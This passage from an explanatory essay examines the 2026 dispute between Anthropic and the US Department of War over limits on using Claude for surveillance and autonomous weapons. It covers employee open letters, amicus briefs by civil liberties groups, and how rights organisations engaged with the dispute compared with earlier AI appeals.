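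The department's conduct does not quite match its warnings. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker quotes. Michael said in November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

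### The letter by Google and OpenAI employees

The Department of War was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In late February, employees of both companies published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously, without human oversight.

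The number of signatures rose quickly. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted 175 people from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the total at more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total reached nearly a thousand after the department designated Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed its deal anyway, evidently against the signatories' wishes.

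The demand covers one use of AI that rights groups have fought for years and another that both camps oppose. It doesn't mention pandemics, self-replication or extinction, even though many people who work at these companies worry about them. The signatories asked their own employers to refuse one customer's request, which an executive could do in an afternoon, whereas the Global Call's signatories had asked every government to agree on prohibitions that nobody had yet drafted.

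More than 100 Google employees who work on AI also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on its Gemini model. In another letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, employees demanded that Google, Microsoft and Amazon tell their workers about contracts with "other repressive state agencies", including the border and deportation authorities. European rights groups had raised similar objections to AI at borders in 2021, but neither 2025 appeal mentions the subject. Employees of the rival companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

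### What the civil liberties groups told the courts

An amicus (friend-of-the-court) brief lets an outsider advise the judges on a case. By October, outsiders had filed 15 in the Washington case alone, according to Anthropic's petition. Rights groups filed on three grounds, some of them more than once.

| Groups | Court | Side | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) | Washington, March; the ACLU and others again in San Francisco, June | Anthropic | Surveillance |
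| Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF and others | San Francisco, March and June | Anthropic | Free speech |
| Access Now, Center for Constitutional Rights, Tech Justice Law and others | San Francisco, March and June | Neither | Laws of war |

The ACLU and CDT made the most detailed case about surveillance in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the attached brief, which described how the military already buys data about Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department, had admitted to buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. Other military buyers got location data from ordinary apps, including a Muslim prayer app. Special Operations Command bought a product that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside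 it and follow one of them elsewhere.

All this predates the dispute, and the groups argued that AI would make it far more intrusive by combining different kinds of data faster than human analysts can. They wrote that the department's assurance that it wanted only "lawful" uses was "cold comfort". They reached the same conclusion as Amodei but gave much more evidence. In a footnote, they called autonomous weapons a matter of public importance but outside the scope of the brief.

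FIRE and its allies relied mainly on the First Amendment in *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026). They argued that people at Anthropic express their values when they design Claude and its safeguards, so the government may not force them to change either. They also argued that the designation was retaliation, and cited Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, joined the brief. Surveillance was probably secondary for some of these groups. FIRE defends speakers whatever their politics, and might well have made the same argument if Anthropic had refused work unrelated to surveillance.

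EFF cared about both issues. It warned, for example, that an agency could use AI to infer from someone's web visits, social media accounts and phone location at prayer times that they belong to a mosque.

The free speech argument could later undermine red lines. If a model's safeguards are protected expression, a company could argue that a law requiring safeguards violates its rights as much as an order to remove them would. Judge Lin's decision does not resolve that question.

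The third set of groups was much less supportive of Anthropic. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) quotes Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law, who said the company's "meager restrictions" must not set the standard because they allow mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States. The groups complained mainly about weapons that are only partly autonomous. They argued that AI can cut the time needed to identify and attack a target from days or weeks to seconds, and that a person approving targets at that speed gives them little real scrutiny.

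They cited an estimate of more than 1,200 civilians killed in Iran, where the department was using Claude in its bombing campaign. The figure doesn't separate out deaths from strikes that Claude helped plan, so it can't measure the harm done by the model. But their point about speed also applies to the Global Call's example on autonomous weapons, which would permit weapons under "meaningful human control". A government could claim such control if an officer pressed a button every few seconds.

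The same groups filed again on 24 June, joined by the Dutch corporate watchdog SOMO. In Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026), they asked the court to remind both sides that the laws of war bind them.

Almost no rights advocates wanted to rely on Anthropic. EFF objected to letting "closed-door contract negotiations" decide how exposed people are to surveillance, and wanted Congress to pass privacy safeguards. The ACLU and CDT support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. A company can change its terms or sell to a less scrupulous owner, and a rival may offer the department what it wants, as OpenAI seems to have done.

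### Why these groups appeared in 2026

At least three of the eight large rights organisations that did not sign the Global Call took part in this dispute: the ACLU, EFF and Access Now. The dispute concerned a specific limit on surveillance that a known agency wanted removed, while the Global Call mentioned human rights only in a broad phrase. This fits the idea that rights groups respond to concrete demands in their own field, but too much else differed for the comparison to prove it.

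A live court case suits these organisations better than an open letter does. The ACLU and EFF employ lawyers who routinely file briefs, and a case has a deadline and a judge who must decide. Each group could also choose its own argument. The ACLU and CDT dealt with autonomous weapons in a footnote, whereas signatories to the Global Call can't opt out of its reference to engineered pandemics. The case didn't require any group to take a position on catastrophic risk, so their participation doesn't show whether they would accept a list that mixes surveillance with such risks.

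The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights were already suing the Trump administration over missile strikes on boats in the Caribbean, so both had reason to challenge the Department of War whatever software it used. A treaty campaign at the United Nations has no such familiar opponent, and an American group that works through Congress and the courts gains little from it in the short run.

The 2026 dispute makes one possible explanation for the absence of some rights groups from the Global Call in 2025 look weaker, namely that they avoided it because employees of AI companies had signed it. EFF joined a brief with an industry coalition in support of Anthropic, and the ACLU called the company's advocacy "laudable". Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft also backed Anthropic, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute*, and Microsoft said it agreed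 with both limits. EFF and the ACLU, at least, will evidently work alongside the industry when they like the cause. Access Now and its allies kept their distance from Anthropic even in this dispute, so the explanation may still hold for them.

The dispute also attracted people with no particular interest in surveillance. Susan Rice, who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, was one of 17 former national security officials who asked for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they objected to the procedure and feared that companies would stop building safeguards. Catholic theologians also supported Anthropic, arguing that its position conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Hegseth's opponents were thus about as varied as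 the coalition the Future of Life Institute had assembled, but they had not agreed on a list of harms.

Warnings about catastrophe could even be a disadvantage in this dispute, because a company that calls its technology dangerous makes it easier for a government to call the company a risk. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to reject the rehearing and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world.

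### Later appeals in 2026

Google employees raised the subject again in April, when more than 560 signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as possible uses of AI. Google was reportedly close to a deal without the protections Anthropic had insisted on.

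This demand was stricter than the one in February because the signatories doubted that anyone could enforce a narrower limit. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so harmful uses could happen without employees' knowledge. Anthropic's surveillance limit has the same weakness, because the supplier can't enforce a contract without knowing what the customer is doing, and an intelligence agency will be reluctant to reveal that. A complete refusal is easier to check, but it also blocks harmless work such as translation or logistics.

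Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the reasons employees gave in their letter, including that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". A civil liberties lawyer and an AI safety researcher could each accept both of these reasons. The letter was for Google's staff to sign, so we can't infer anything from the absence of rights organisations.

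The same is largely true of "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development. Slowing progress at the most advanced companies might delay more powerful surveillance systems, but it would not stop an agency from searching location data with the models it already has. The employees want help restraining their own industry from the same government whose actions the ACLU and EFF want Congress to restrict. Someone could support both demands, but a rights group that is suing the administration may hesitate to give it more influence over AI companies.

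The Rome Declaration, another 2026 appeal, concerns AI and nuclear weapons. A rights advocate could sign it only because they fear nuclear war, so their signature would be weak evidence that a mixed list had worked.
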